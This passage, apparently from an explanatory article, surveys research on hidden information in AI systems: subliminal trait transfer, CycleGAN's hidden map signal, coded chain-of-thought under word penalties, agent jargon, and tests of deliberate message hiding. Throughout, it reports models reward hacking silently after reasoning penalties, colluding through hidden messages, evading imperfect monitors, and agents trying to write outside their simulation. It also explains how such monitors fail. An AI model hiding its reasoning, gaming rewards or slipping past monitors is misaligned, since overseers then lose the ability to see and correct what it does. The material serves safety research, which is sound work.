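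Filtering the text can also miss information that never appears in it. Tang and colleagues had students write their own text, while the teacher supplied only its probabilities for each next token. They screened the text for the teacher's favorite animal, but the probabilities still favored words for that animal. When they limited training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded 43 animal-name tokens, transfer of the preference fell sharply, though it did not disappear between two copies of the same model.

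### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when the teacher and student were the same model. The two-weight example suggests why. If the student were a different model, its numbers might depend on *b* − *a*. Training it to match a higher number would then lower its *a* and weaken its preference for owls.

Some later results are consistent with this. Dubiński and colleagues trained Nvidia's Nemotron model on answers from their letter-counting teacher, a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Nemotron scored 9.5 percent, against 9.3 percent for its control. Nemotron could learn the skill, since direct training raised its score to 81 percent.

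Tang and colleagues nevertheless found weak transfer between different models. They varied what the teacher and student had in common, trained thousands of students on number lists, and counted how many students favored the teacher's animal more than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
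| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Each rise is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability that the student names the animal. Even in the last row, 774 students beat every control, while chance would rarely produce more than 229. Transfer therefore doesn't require shared starting weights, but sharing them makes a large difference in Pythia. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so those results may overstate the risk in ordinary use.

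A shared origin helped less consistently when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, and the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different models with number lists.

### The dispute over the cause

An early explanation of subliminal learning was token entanglement. A model that raises the probability of "owl" may also raise the probability of an unrelated token such as "087", because it uses some of the same internal machinery for both. Simon Schrodi and colleagues showed that the effect persists when the training data contains no such linked tokens. They traced it to divergence tokens, the few places in a list where teachers with different favorites would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that excluding those places from training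 eliminates the effect.

This locates the signal but doesn't explain how training on numbers makes a student prefer owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that also works for a teacher with unchanged weights. A steering vector is a fixed set of values added to a model's internal activity to push its behavior in one direction. They found that the prompt "You love cats" acts much like such a vector and that the student learns a similar one from the numbers. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer. In their account, transfer between different models is weak because the same vector affects unrelated text differently in each model.

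Other results limit this account. Hadley and Gultepe found the expected vector in students whose teachers had been steered directly, but not in students of prompted teachers. Dubiński and colleagues trained a steering vector for letter counting, and it reached 49 percent accuracy, while their best student reached 60 percent. The vector failed completely on counts higher than any in its training, where the student still got 11 percent right. A single vector may explain simple preferences in some models, but not everything that students learned.

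Nief and colleagues questioned whether the effect was more than a side effect of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can use. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student of a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13 percent without a system prompt. The original model mentioned them in 9 percent.

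Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison and got the same peak at intermediate ranks. The peak came from training every rank with the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. With about 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favorite animal 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 lists, training all the weights produced strong transfer too. Tang and colleagues also found transfer in Pythia without LoRA.

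LoRA is therefore not necessary, although it greatly strengthens the effect when data is limited. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting training favors simple changes. Liking cats may be a simpler way to fit the teacher's lists than memorizing them, especially when there are many lists. The researchers chose the learning rate that gave the strongest trait in each case, so their percentages show what can happen under favorable settings. The same data may be almost harmless in one training run and change a model's preferences in another.

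### Is this steganography?

Subliminal learning looks much like steganography to someone inspecting the data, because the lists seem ordinary but carry information that a careful reader would miss. The shared starting weights work somewhat like a key, since a student without them usually learns much less from the lists.

In Simmons's subliminal channel, the sender picks a bit and then chooses an encryption key to convey it. The teacher model that favors owls has no message to send, and nobody can read the word "owl" in its numbers. The trait appears only after training, as a change in what the student model tends to say. This is steganography if the term covers any hidden information, but not if it requires an agent that actively avoids detection.

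Someone could also use the effect to encode a trait deliberately. Oskar Hollinsworth of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, reviewed the study for *Nature*. He told Live Science that someone could give a model a hidden malicious goal and publish useful-looking training data that the model had written. Anyone who trained the same base model on that data might pass the goal on to their own model. The data might look no different from data that carried a trait by accident. Hollinsworth thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies.

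## How can training for one goal lead a system to hide information?

Unlike subliminal learning, incidental encoding starts with rewarding a system for something other than hiding information. The classic case is CycleGAN, the image-translation system that hid details of aerial photographs in street maps. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) investigates how this happened.

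### The roof details that came back

The system was trained on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps. They were not paired, so training never provided the correct map for a given photograph. Instead, it imposed two conditions.

One condition was that every output look real. A separate network, called a discriminator, learned to tell real maps from generated ones, and the system scored better when the discriminator classified its maps as real. Another discriminator did the same for photographs.

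The other condition was that when the system turned a photograph into a map and the map back into a photograph, the result had to match the original as closely as possible. This was meant to keep the maps accurate. If the system drew a river in the wrong place, the river would also be in the wrong place in the rebuilt photograph, and the score would fall.

When the system turned photographs into maps and back again, it recovered details that the maps did not appear to contain. One photograph, which the system had not seen in training, showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. In the system's map, the roof was solid gray. When the system turned this map back into a photograph, the dots reappeared exactly where they had been. Chu and his coauthors saw similar results with nearly every photograph they tried, and when they trained the system on other kinds of images.

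An ordinary street map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the original photograph, because it leaves out roof patterns, trees and much else. Suppose that 1,024 different photographs all correspond to the same street map. To rebuild each photograph correctly, the system has to make a different version of the map for each one, which takes at least 10 extra bits per map. But to pass the discriminator, the maps need flat areas of color, which seem to leave no room for the extra bits.

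### Where the system put the missing detail

When the researchers increased the contrast within small areas of the generated maps, they found a fine pattern in regions that had seemed empty. Real maps from the training data did not show this pattern after the same processing.

To test whether the system relied on the pattern, the researchers added random noise to 50 generated maps before turning them back into photographs. Noise with a typical size of three brightness levels out of the usual 256, too little for a person to see, disrupted the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Saving the map as a JPEG, which makes the file smaller by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, also destroyed the reconstruction.

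Smoother noise, which changed neighboring pixels together, did very little damage. It affected the broad shapes that people see as the map, so most of the information about the photograph must have been in the faint pixel-by-pixel variation rather than in the roads and buildings.

In another test, the researchers pasted a tree onto a grassy field in a photograph, then made a second version with the tree in a different spot. Each tree changed the generated map slightly, and the changes spread far beyond the tree's location. When the researchers added both sets of changes to the original map, the system produced a photograph with both trees. The same changes did not reliably produce a tree when added to an unrelated map. The hidden pattern therefore had some regular structure, but its meaning depended on the map that contained it.

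The researchers could also start from almost any map and get almost any photograph from it by adding a faint pattern. The pattern they needed became fainter as training went on. The half of the system that made maps was learning to write the hidden signal, while the half that made photographs was becoming more sensitive to it. In the prisoners' problem, the two accomplices agree on a key in advance, but here joint training replaced that agreement.

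The hiding was poor by Cachin's standard, since anyone who compared the generated maps with real ones under high contrast could see a difference. The pattern survived training because the discriminator, the only check on it, either missed it or penalized it too little to remove it.

### When a reward makes hiding worthwhile

CycleGAN hid information because it had to meet two requirements at once. The roof dots had to be recoverable from the map, and the map had to look like an ordinary one, which wouldn't show them. Neither requirement would have led to hiding on its own. The system could have dropped the dots if it hadn't needed to reconstruct the photo, or drawn them visibly if there had been no discriminator.

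One possible remedy is to give the information a legitimate place, which doesn't require detecting the hidden signal. Chu and his coauthors proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, alongside red, green and blue, where the system could store whatever it needed to reconstruct the original image. They had not yet tested the idea. They also warned that when training feeds one network's output into another, one network may learn to exploit the other's sensitivities.

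Language models can face the same two demands. A model might have to pass information to another model, or to a later step of its own reasoning, while part of its training penalizes text that shows the information openly. But CycleGAN could rebuild the roof only if the dots were somewhere in the map, whereas a language model often doesn't need to write down what it is going to do. If training penalizes certain words and the model can succeed without them, it can just leave them out. A code becomes useful only if the model needs the information to be in the text.

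So when something disappears from a model's output, that is weak evidence of steganography. Researchers also need to show that the information is still there in another form and that the model uses it.

### Hidden messages from badly chosen rewards

Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, looked for this kind of hiding between language models that exchange text. In one version, they used reinforcement learning to change the models' weights. In the other, they kept the weights fixed, and separate models used the results of earlier attempts to rewrite the communicating models' instructions.

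Researchers found that a misspecified reward, which reinforces something other than what the developer wants, could lead models to collude by hiding messages in ordinary language. The collusion was unintended in the sense that it came from the incentive to achieve a result. This was real steganography, used for messaging, and it resembles CycleGAN in that one party wrote the signal and another had learned to read it.

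Mathew and colleagues designed both methods to bring out steganography reliably, so their finding shows that it can happen, but it could be much rarer in ordinary training. They also report that two standard precautions, monitoring the messages and having another model reword them, were not fully effective.

Many companies adjust agents in a way similar to the version with fixed weights. They change the instructions, see whether results improve, and keep the changes that help. This process selects for whatever raises the score, even though the developer never trains the model.

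### Penalizing words in a model's reasoning

A single model can also play both roles, because it reads its own chain of thought. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, tested what happens when training penalizes words that a model needs for its reasoning. They worried that developers might use such penalties, the obvious method, to remove unpleasant or suspicious remarks from a model's reasoning before customers see it.

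In the simplest task, the model had to work out which side of a coin was up after a series of flips. It learned the starting side and then read, for each flip, whether the coin had landed on the same side as before or the other one. In training, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 points for a wrong one, provided the format was right, and lost points when a program found forbidden words such as "Heads" and "Tails" in its reasoning.

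The table compares the model's options under the scoring rule. In the first stage, the penalty for *n* uses of the forbidden words was 1 − e^(−0.075*n*), or about 0.53 points for ten uses. The table assumes that open and coded reasoning are both 98 percent accurate, the figure researchers measured for the trained model, and that a model with no useful reasoning is right half the time.

| What the model writes | Average points for the answer | Penalty | Total |
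|---|---|---|---|
| Open reasoning with ten forbidden words | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Reasoning that never tracks the coin | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Reasoning with substitutes for the forbidden words | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |

Open reasoning now scores lower than guessing, and reasoning that replaces the words "heads" and "tails" with substitutes scores best. In successful runs the model learned to do this, writing "R" for heads and "L" for tails in one run and other pairs of letters in others. The letters had no obvious connection to the words they replaced.

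The researchers then tested whether the model was using the letters. They started its reasoning with a fixed letter, regardless of the coin's true state. Accuracy fell from 98 percent to 56 percent with "R" and to 55 percent with "L", close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When they started the reasoning with the same words but no letter, accuracy stayed at 98 percent. The model was therefore reading the coin's state from the letters, and it answered incorrectly when given the wrong one.

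To get this result, the researchers let the model master the task before introducing any penalties, adjusted the training to keep its wording varied, and deducted 2 points for very short responses so that it would not just stop reasoning. Even with this help, only one of the three runs in the main experiment produced a working code within six hours.

The substitutes were less mysterious in a multiplication task, where each one got past the program but a person would have understood it immediately. After the researchers penalized the asterisk as a multiplication sign, the model wrote "times". When they penalized that and several related words, it switched to a typesetting command for a multiplication dot. They then forbade about 70 terms, and the model used a rare character that looks much like an asterisk.

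### Substitutes for words the model had never seen

A model might memorize a replacement for each forbidden word. To see whether it could learn something more general, Skaf and colleagues used short stories with questions about what the characters believed or intended. They penalized the model for using certain characters' names in its reasoning, then tested it on stories with names that had not appeared in training.

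The model used fewer names in both sets of stories. Its accuracy dropped at first, presumably because it is hard to keep track of who believes what without naming anyone, then recovered as the model began to use nicknames and other substitutes. It began replacing the new names almost as soon as the penalized ones. It had learned a general habit of replacing names, although it never stopped using them completely.

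Skaf and colleagues worry that a model that learns to disguise harmless things could start disguising serious ones. For example, a developer who penalizes swearing in a model's reasoning might teach it to disguise other things. Their experiment doesn't show this. It used names, which are a clear category, and nobody knows what category a model would infer from penalties on something vaguer, such as bad intentions.

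Skaf and colleagues call the results steganographic because the monitor can't detect the reasoning and the model depends on the particular words it writes. However, the monitor was a program that looked for an exact list of words, and they acknowledge that a more capable monitor might follow reasoning that gets past a simple one. Someone who read "R" and "L" in an exercise about coin flips would probably work out the code in a minute. The text also still appears to be about a coin, which makes it closer to encoded reasoning than to steganographic reasoning. Steganographic reasoning is much harder to learn, as the title of *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) indicates.

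### When the words disappear but the behavior stays

In the coin task, the model had to write down the coin's state or something that stood for it. Reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the developer did not intend, often doesn't require the model to write down its plan. For example, a model may be able to change a test so that it always passes, instead of fixing the program, without first writing "I will change the test".

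In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model learned to hide information after they trained it against a monitor of its reasoning. According to Skaf and colleagues, penalizing mentions of a particular hack removed them from the reasoning, but the model kept using the hack. Training still rewarded the model for using the hack, and now also for not mentioning it.

Skaf and colleagues point out that nobody had shown the remaining text to contain a code. At least two simpler explanations are possible. The written reasoning may have stopped contributing to the result, or the model may have done the necessary work internally. A language model performs a large calculation for every token it writes, and researchers have shown that it can use the extra calculations even when the tokens are meaningless dots. In that case, longer text helps the model even though the choice of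 words carries no information.

On this evidence, the model that Baker and colleagues studied omitted information rather than encoding it. For someone who relies on reading the reasoning, omission can be as harmful as a code, since both leave the monitor with nothing to object to. But they call for different responses. A better reader might find a code in the text, and rewriting the text might destroy it, but neither method can help if the information was never written down.

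### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave the results of a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google released. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

Over the course of the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features that usually accompany reward hacking became 26 percent more common in its solutions. Someone who tracked only the terms would have concluded that the training was working. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the beginning to 36.4 percent by the end.

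A monitor that relied on the model to mention its hacks would have missed about one in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. If the total number of hacks grew by the same 26 percent as the telltale features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. The model's reasoning still mentioned most hacks, so the penalty made the reasoning less informative but not useless.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, and makes it unlikely that the model just stopped commenting on its hacks as it became more practiced.

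The figures record how often the model mentioned a hack and how often it took one silently, so they are evidence of omission. To establish that the model used a code, Google would have had to find other words in the reasoning that stood for the hack and show that changing them changed what the model did, as Skaf and colleagues did with their letters. The figures can be explained without a code, because a model can avoid the penalty by taking a shortcut without mentioning it, and that behavior is far easier for training to produce.

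Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who sees a model discuss a shortcut learns that the task or its scoring has a flaw, and can fix it. Penalizing the discussion removes that warning without fixing the flaw. It could also undermine the monitoring of chains of thought, in which Google DeepMind has made a significant investment, according to its *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026). The same team is preparing for a time when such monitoring no longer works, and expects to rely then on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to hold even if a model works against its developers.

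### Penalties that depend on getting caught

Even if developers don't penalize a system's reasoning, it can still have an incentive to hide information, because they penalize bad actions and can only penalize the ones they detect. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule.

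Suppose an agent earns 1 point for success, and succeeds 40 percent of the time if it follows the rules and 90 percent of the time if it breaks them. The monitor catches 10 percent of violations and takes away 3 points for each one it catches. An agent that follows the rules earns 0.4 points on average, while one that breaks them earns 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points, so training favors violations. Raising the penalty to 6 points would lower the average for violations to 0.3. But if the agent then learned to avoid detection, so that the monitor caught only 5 percent of violations, the average would go back up to 0.6.

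More training can make a monitored system less safe, because it gives the agent more practice at getting past the monitor. Baum accepts that a better monitor helps but expects the agent to adapt to it. Training can also favor motivated reasoning, according to a similar analysis, even when nobody scores the reasoning directly. For example, an agent might convince itself that a safety rule doesn't apply to the case at hand. A monitor could read the whole argument, since none of it would be in code, but the argument would be a poor guide to why the agent acted as it did.

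This argument describes incentives but does not measure how strong they are in practice. If breaking the rules hardly improves the chance of success, even a weak monitor is enough to make honesty the better strategy. Besides improving detection, developers can therefore design tasks that an agent can complete without breaking rules.

### Private vocabulary without a wish for privacy

Text can also become hard to follow when training or circumstances put no pressure on it to stay readable. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two agents to negotiate with each other over a set of objects. The agents earned points for good deals but none for grammatical English, and their messages turned into repetitive strings that looked like nonsense. The researchers changed the training to keep the language humanlike. News reports then claimed that the company had shut down an AI in alarm because it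 had invented a secret language. One of the researchers spent considerable effort correcting these reports, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026).

A similar story appeared in September 2026, about an experiment by Emergence, an AI laboratory in New York. Emergence had placed 80 agents in eight simulated towns for 16 days, where they held jobs, earned money, voted and built up reputations. Seven of the towns each ran on a single company's model, and the eighth mixed several. Within days the agents were using expressions that nobody had given them. A typical headline was Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026).

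In the first days, according to SmarterArticles, human reviewers could not follow roughly 55 percent of the messages from agents running on Google's Gemini, about half from those on OpenAI's model, more than 40 percent from those on Anthropic's Claude and about 20 percent from those on DeepSeek. They could generally understand the agents on Qwen and Mistral.

Many of the expressions make sense once someone explains them. A "cold read" was a check by someone with no stake in the result, and the agents in the mixed town used the term 1,472 times. "Clean null" meant a confirmed absence of signal, as opposed to missing data. "The ledger remembers", which appeared more than 5,000 times, was a warning that past behavior would count. One Claude agent praised "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", meaning a document that had improved through three independent reviews.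 SmarterArticles calls this compression, because a short phrase replaces a longer explanation.

Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026) quotes a DeepSeek agent's remark that "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage here meant a tax on idle wealth, but that definition does little to explain the rest of the remark.

Andrea Baronchelli, who has spent twenty years studying how groups come to share words, objected to the dramatic accounts. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, writes that nobody has shown that the agents invented a whole new language or deliberately hid their conversations. Some messages were compressed, others relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. Emergence also ran each town only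 once, so it is unclear how regularly such expressions would develop.

Shared words can spread without any plan. In a simple version of the naming game, two agents meet and one uses a name for an object. If the other doesn't know the name, it adds it to its list. If it does, both drop every other name. After many such meetings the whole group uses one name, though each agent saw only its own conversations. People behaved similarly in an experiment that Baronchelli and Damon Centola published in 2015. Pairs earned money for giving the same name to a face, and in well-mixed groups a single name took over.

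Larger collections of messages are consistent with this. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports on names in more than 2.5 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler simulated worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared. In the towns and on the social network, shorter names were more likely to catch on, as one would expect if they saved effort. Separate groups settled on different names for the same kinds of objects, so learning one group's vocabulary might not help with understanding another's. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) mentions that agents developed less slang when models from different companies took part, possibly because those models started with fewer habits in common.

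Most names that spread through a town within hours were for tools and proposals. But after agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names appeared. The agents may have needed words for what they were doing, which doesn't by itself suggest concealment. Still, the episode shows that a shared vocabulary can help a group pursue its goals, including ones its developers did not plan for.

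Jargon like this is a problem for oversight, even though it is in plain view and therefore not steganography. Satya Nitta, the executive chair of Emergence, distinguishes between being able to observe a system and being able to understand it. A company might keep every message its agents send and still not know what they have agreed to do. A monitor that got used to strange phrases might also stop investigating them.

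Private meanings can also develop in text that looks normal. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found in *Despite Instructions* that some pairs of agents came to share such meanings just by cooperating repeatedly.

### Odd words in a model's own reasoning

Strange vocabulary has also turned up in the reasoning of single models. The best-known examples come from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In excerpts published that year by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, ordinary words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" keep appearing where their usual meanings make little sense.

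Reinforcement learning may explain how peculiar phrases arise without any intent to hide information. If the score depends on the final answer, such a phrase doesn't lower it as long as the answer is right. A phrase that happened to appear in many successful attempts could become more frequent even if it didn't contribute to them. The Facebook agents drifted away from English for much the same reason.

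The words could also have taken on a meaning useful to the model, as "cold read" did for the agents in the simulated town. A deliberate code seems less likely, because the model would have to control what it writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, reports that reasoning models have difficulty doing this even when asked.

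The coin experiment suggests how to tell these possibilities apart. Researchers could remove the odd words from a model's reasoning, or swap them for others, and let the model continue. If its answers stayed the same, the words were probably filler. If its answers changed, the words mattered, and researchers could then compare the places where the model used them to find out what they stood for.

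## Can current models hide messages or reasoning when they try?

So far, the hiding has been a by-product of training. To test whether models can hide things deliberately, researchers ask them to, usually tell them how, and sometimes train them to do it. A model that fails with this much help is unlikely to succeed without it. Success shows only that a model can hide things, which it may never do in ordinary use.

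### The skills involved

To exchange hidden messages, a sender and receiver have to agree on a code. The sender then has to apply the code while writing text that still makes sense, and the receiver has to decode the message. To hide its reasoning, a model also has to store intermediate results in the text it writes. At each step, it has to decode the last result, calculate the next one and hide that too.

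*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) lists what different kinds of steganography require of a model. The simplest kind, altering an existing text, requires only that both sides share a set of symbols and the rules for encoding and decoding. Perfectly secure steganography is much harder, because both sides need a one-time pad (a random key used only once) and the sender has to estimate its own token probabilities and at least approximate a minimum-entropy coupling. Models at the time had limited steganographic abilities, but these were growing quickly, and GPT-4 was well ahead of earlier models.

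A year later, *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models* (Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues, 2025) still described models' abilities as rudimentary. Models did much better when given explicit guidance about the method, which suggests that part of the difficulty was finding a good method.

*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary software tools greatly extend agents' ability to hide messages, although agreeing on the details without prior contact remains difficult. Tests of models without tools may therefore underestimate what agents that can run programs are able to hide.

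### Where messages get lost

In most tests, one copy of a model tries to hide a message and another tries to recover it, and researchers count how many messages are recovered. This count doesn't distinguish the sender's failures from the receiver's. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined the two roles separately.

Researchers tested three of the smaller commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each wrote 2,400 replies to ordinary requests and tried to hide a short message in every one, following one of six rules. The same model, given the reply and the rule, then tried to recover the message. Gemini recovered 89 percent of its messages, Claude 59 percent and GPT 53 percent. The researchers supplied the rule for both hiding and recovering the message, so the models did not have to agree on a code.

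The researchers also wrote a program to search each reply for its message. It found 168 messages that the receiving model had missed, so in those cases the sending model had put the message in its reply.

Some attempts to hide a message failed because the reply was too short. One rule assigned each letter of the message a fixed place in the reply. GPT-5.4 mini put 78 percent of letters in the right place on average, and got every letter right in 210 of 400 replies. A variant of the rule needed almost twice as many sentences, and the model succeeded in only 17 of 400 replies. In 337 of the failures, the reply was too short to hold the message.

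Four of the rules specified how to turn a message into symbols but not where to put the symbols in the text. Gemini often put them in places the researchers had not expected. Under one of these rules, their program at first found no messages, although Gemini recovered 331 of 400. The researchers then studied the replies and added six more patterns to the program, which found messages in 706 replies, 675 of them Gemini's. To rule out coincidence, they searched 1,500 replies for unrelated messages and found none.

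When the program also searched for the extra patterns, it found the message in 71 percent of Gemini's replies, up from 43 percent, which moved Gemini from last place to first. An observer who searches only for familiar patterns could likewise mistake the most capable sender for the least capable.

Receivers differed even more than senders. The researchers gave all three models the same 158 replies carrying messages in one of the unexpected patterns. Gemini, which had written 153 of the replies, recovered 157 of the messages, while GPT-5.4 mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

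To see why, the researchers divided decoding into two steps, picking out the hidden symbols and turning them into a message. They gave Claude and GPT 72 of Gemini's replies and told them how to find the symbols. Claude picked out exactly the right symbols in only 31 replies and GPT in 29. When the researchers supplied the correct symbols, Claude worked out 56 of the messages and GPT all 72. The main obstacle was therefore picking out the symbols. This may have been hard partly because the patterns depended on the letters in each word, while language models process text as tokens.

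Successful recovery can also involve guessing. When the researchers replaced the whole hidden message with a new one, Gemini returned the new message in 48 of 49 cases. But when they changed a single letter, it returned the original in 44 of 58 cases and the altered version in four. For example, it read "meeia molds us" as "media molds us". This correction helps with familiar words but not with a password or a random key, so the recovery rates may overstate how reliably these models could pass on arbitrary data.

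### An early hint of hidden reasoning

It is harder to show that a model has hidden its reasoning. If it writes about gardening and then gives the right answer to a math problem, it may have solved the problem internally, without using the text. Researchers need to show that the text helped the model reach the answer.

In 2025, Artur Zolkowski and colleagues found that leading models could pass hidden messages, and reported what looked like an early sign of hidden reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had to keep track of a direction through a series of moves while writing about something else. When the researchers told it to hide its working in the text, it answered correctly about 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.1 percent when it hid nothing.

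Julian Schulz, Lukas Fülle and Rieke Fruengel repeated this experiment in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. They used seven models of similar ability to GPT-4.5 because it was no longer available. They noticed that the instructions for hiding the working also explained the tracking task again. When they added that explanation to the comparison prompt, without asking for any hiding, accuracy rose by 3.6 to 8.3 percentage points in six of the seven models.

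Against this fairer baseline, only two models still did better when told to hide their working, by 3.7 and 5.3 points in a larger follow-up. But the researchers did no better than guessing when they tried to recover the working from either model's text, and replies with more accurate hidden working were no more likely to end in the right answer. The instructions therefore helped these two models in some way other than through hidden reasoning.

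### Three behaviors compared

The main experiments by Schulz and his coauthors are relevant to his earlier safety argument, which fails if a model can hide dangerous reasoning from the monitor in text that seems to be about something else.

The researchers gave models an ordinary question to answer and a hidden task to carry out at the same time. In the simplest task, the model starts with 0 and follows a list of instructions, each of which either keeps the number or switches it between 0 and 1. For "switch, keep, switch, switch", the correct values after each step are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Another task is a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and each move rearranges the cups.

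The shell game is useful because it is hard to do internally. A model can add up a list of switches in parallel, without writing down the intermediate values. Under a standard conjecture in computer science, no model of fixed size can track the ball this way through a long enough shell game, so the model has to write down where the ball is.

The researchers compared three behaviors. In messaging, they gave the model the values, and it only had to hide them in its answer. In encoded reasoning, the model worked out the values itself and wrote them in an unreadable code, without hiding the code. In steganographic reasoning, it had to work out the values and hide them in its answer.

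The researchers also measured how often each model got the final value right with no written working, and with ordinary written reasoning. Accuracy with hidden reasoning has to be higher than accuracy with no written working to show that the hidden text helps.

The observer, another model called GPT-5 mini, rated how out of place each answer looked. It did not have a description of the code. If it had, it could have read most of the hidden values directly, so this method of hiding was far weaker than the undetectable methods in the theorems.

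The researchers switched off the models' chain of thought and had the models hide the values in their answers. Models have limited control over their chain of thought, so a failure to hide the values there might have shown only that lack of control.

### How much help the models needed

The least intensive test gave eight models only instructions and worked examples. Several could pass messages accurately in text that looked normal. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, encoded 87 percent of values correctly with an average suspicion score of 1.2, where 1 is the lowest possible. When models had to hide their reasoning instead, they could be accurate or inconspicuous, but essentially none managed both.

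Models usually hid the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance. The researchers infer that the models worked out those first values internally and copied them into the text, but did not read them back to calculate the rest. This would count as hidden messaging but not hidden reasoning. In the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than with no written reasoning, and giving GPT-5.5 more examples did not help.

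The researchers next used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba. They rewarded it for hiding five values correctly and reduced the reward when the observer found the text suspicious. The model learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about a hundred training steps. In steganographic reasoning, its encoding accuracy, the share of values the researchers could decode correctly, reached 69 percent and was still at that level after 760 steps.

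That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the hidden values were all 0 or 1 and guessing alone would score 50 percent. A model that got the first two values right and guessed the other three would score 70 percent on average. Qwen got the first value right but was close to chance from the third onward. Letting it invent its own code did not help, and its score stayed between 54 and 59 percent.

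Reinforcement learning can only reward a behavior that the model happens to produce. In the strongest test, the researchers instead used supervised fine-tuning, training six models directly on answers that contained correctly hidden values. The table shows how many training steps each model took to reach 95 percent encoding accuracy. The running sum is a version of the switching task with three possible values.

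| Model | Messaging, running sum | Reasoning, running sum | Messaging, shell game | Reasoning, shell game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

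Models learned steganographic reasoning in six of the eleven cases, and learning it took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Encoded reasoning took at most 200 steps in every case. Some of the failures are less conclusive because the researchers ended the runs for Inkling, and for Qwen on the shell game, after only twice as many steps as messaging had needed.

When a model did learn, the improvement could be sudden. On the running sum, Qwen got no full sequence right in the first 4,300 steps, and its success rate stayed below 10 percent until about step 9,500. It then passed 90 percent within roughly 900 steps. A developer who tested the model at step 9,000 would have had little warning that it was about to learn the task.

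To check whether the successful models used their hidden values, the researchers changed one value partway through and let the model continue. After the first three or four positions, no model returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, as they would if calculating from the hidden text, while others lost track completely. The researchers call this good but not conclusive evidence of hidden reasoning.

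They attribute the difficulty to how much steganographic reasoning requires at once. To produce a token, the model has to decode the last value, update it, encode the result and continue a sensible answer to the original question, all in a single pass through its network. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only part of this work. The experiments did not test this explanation directly, but it fits the one case in which models learned easily.

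### The packing problem

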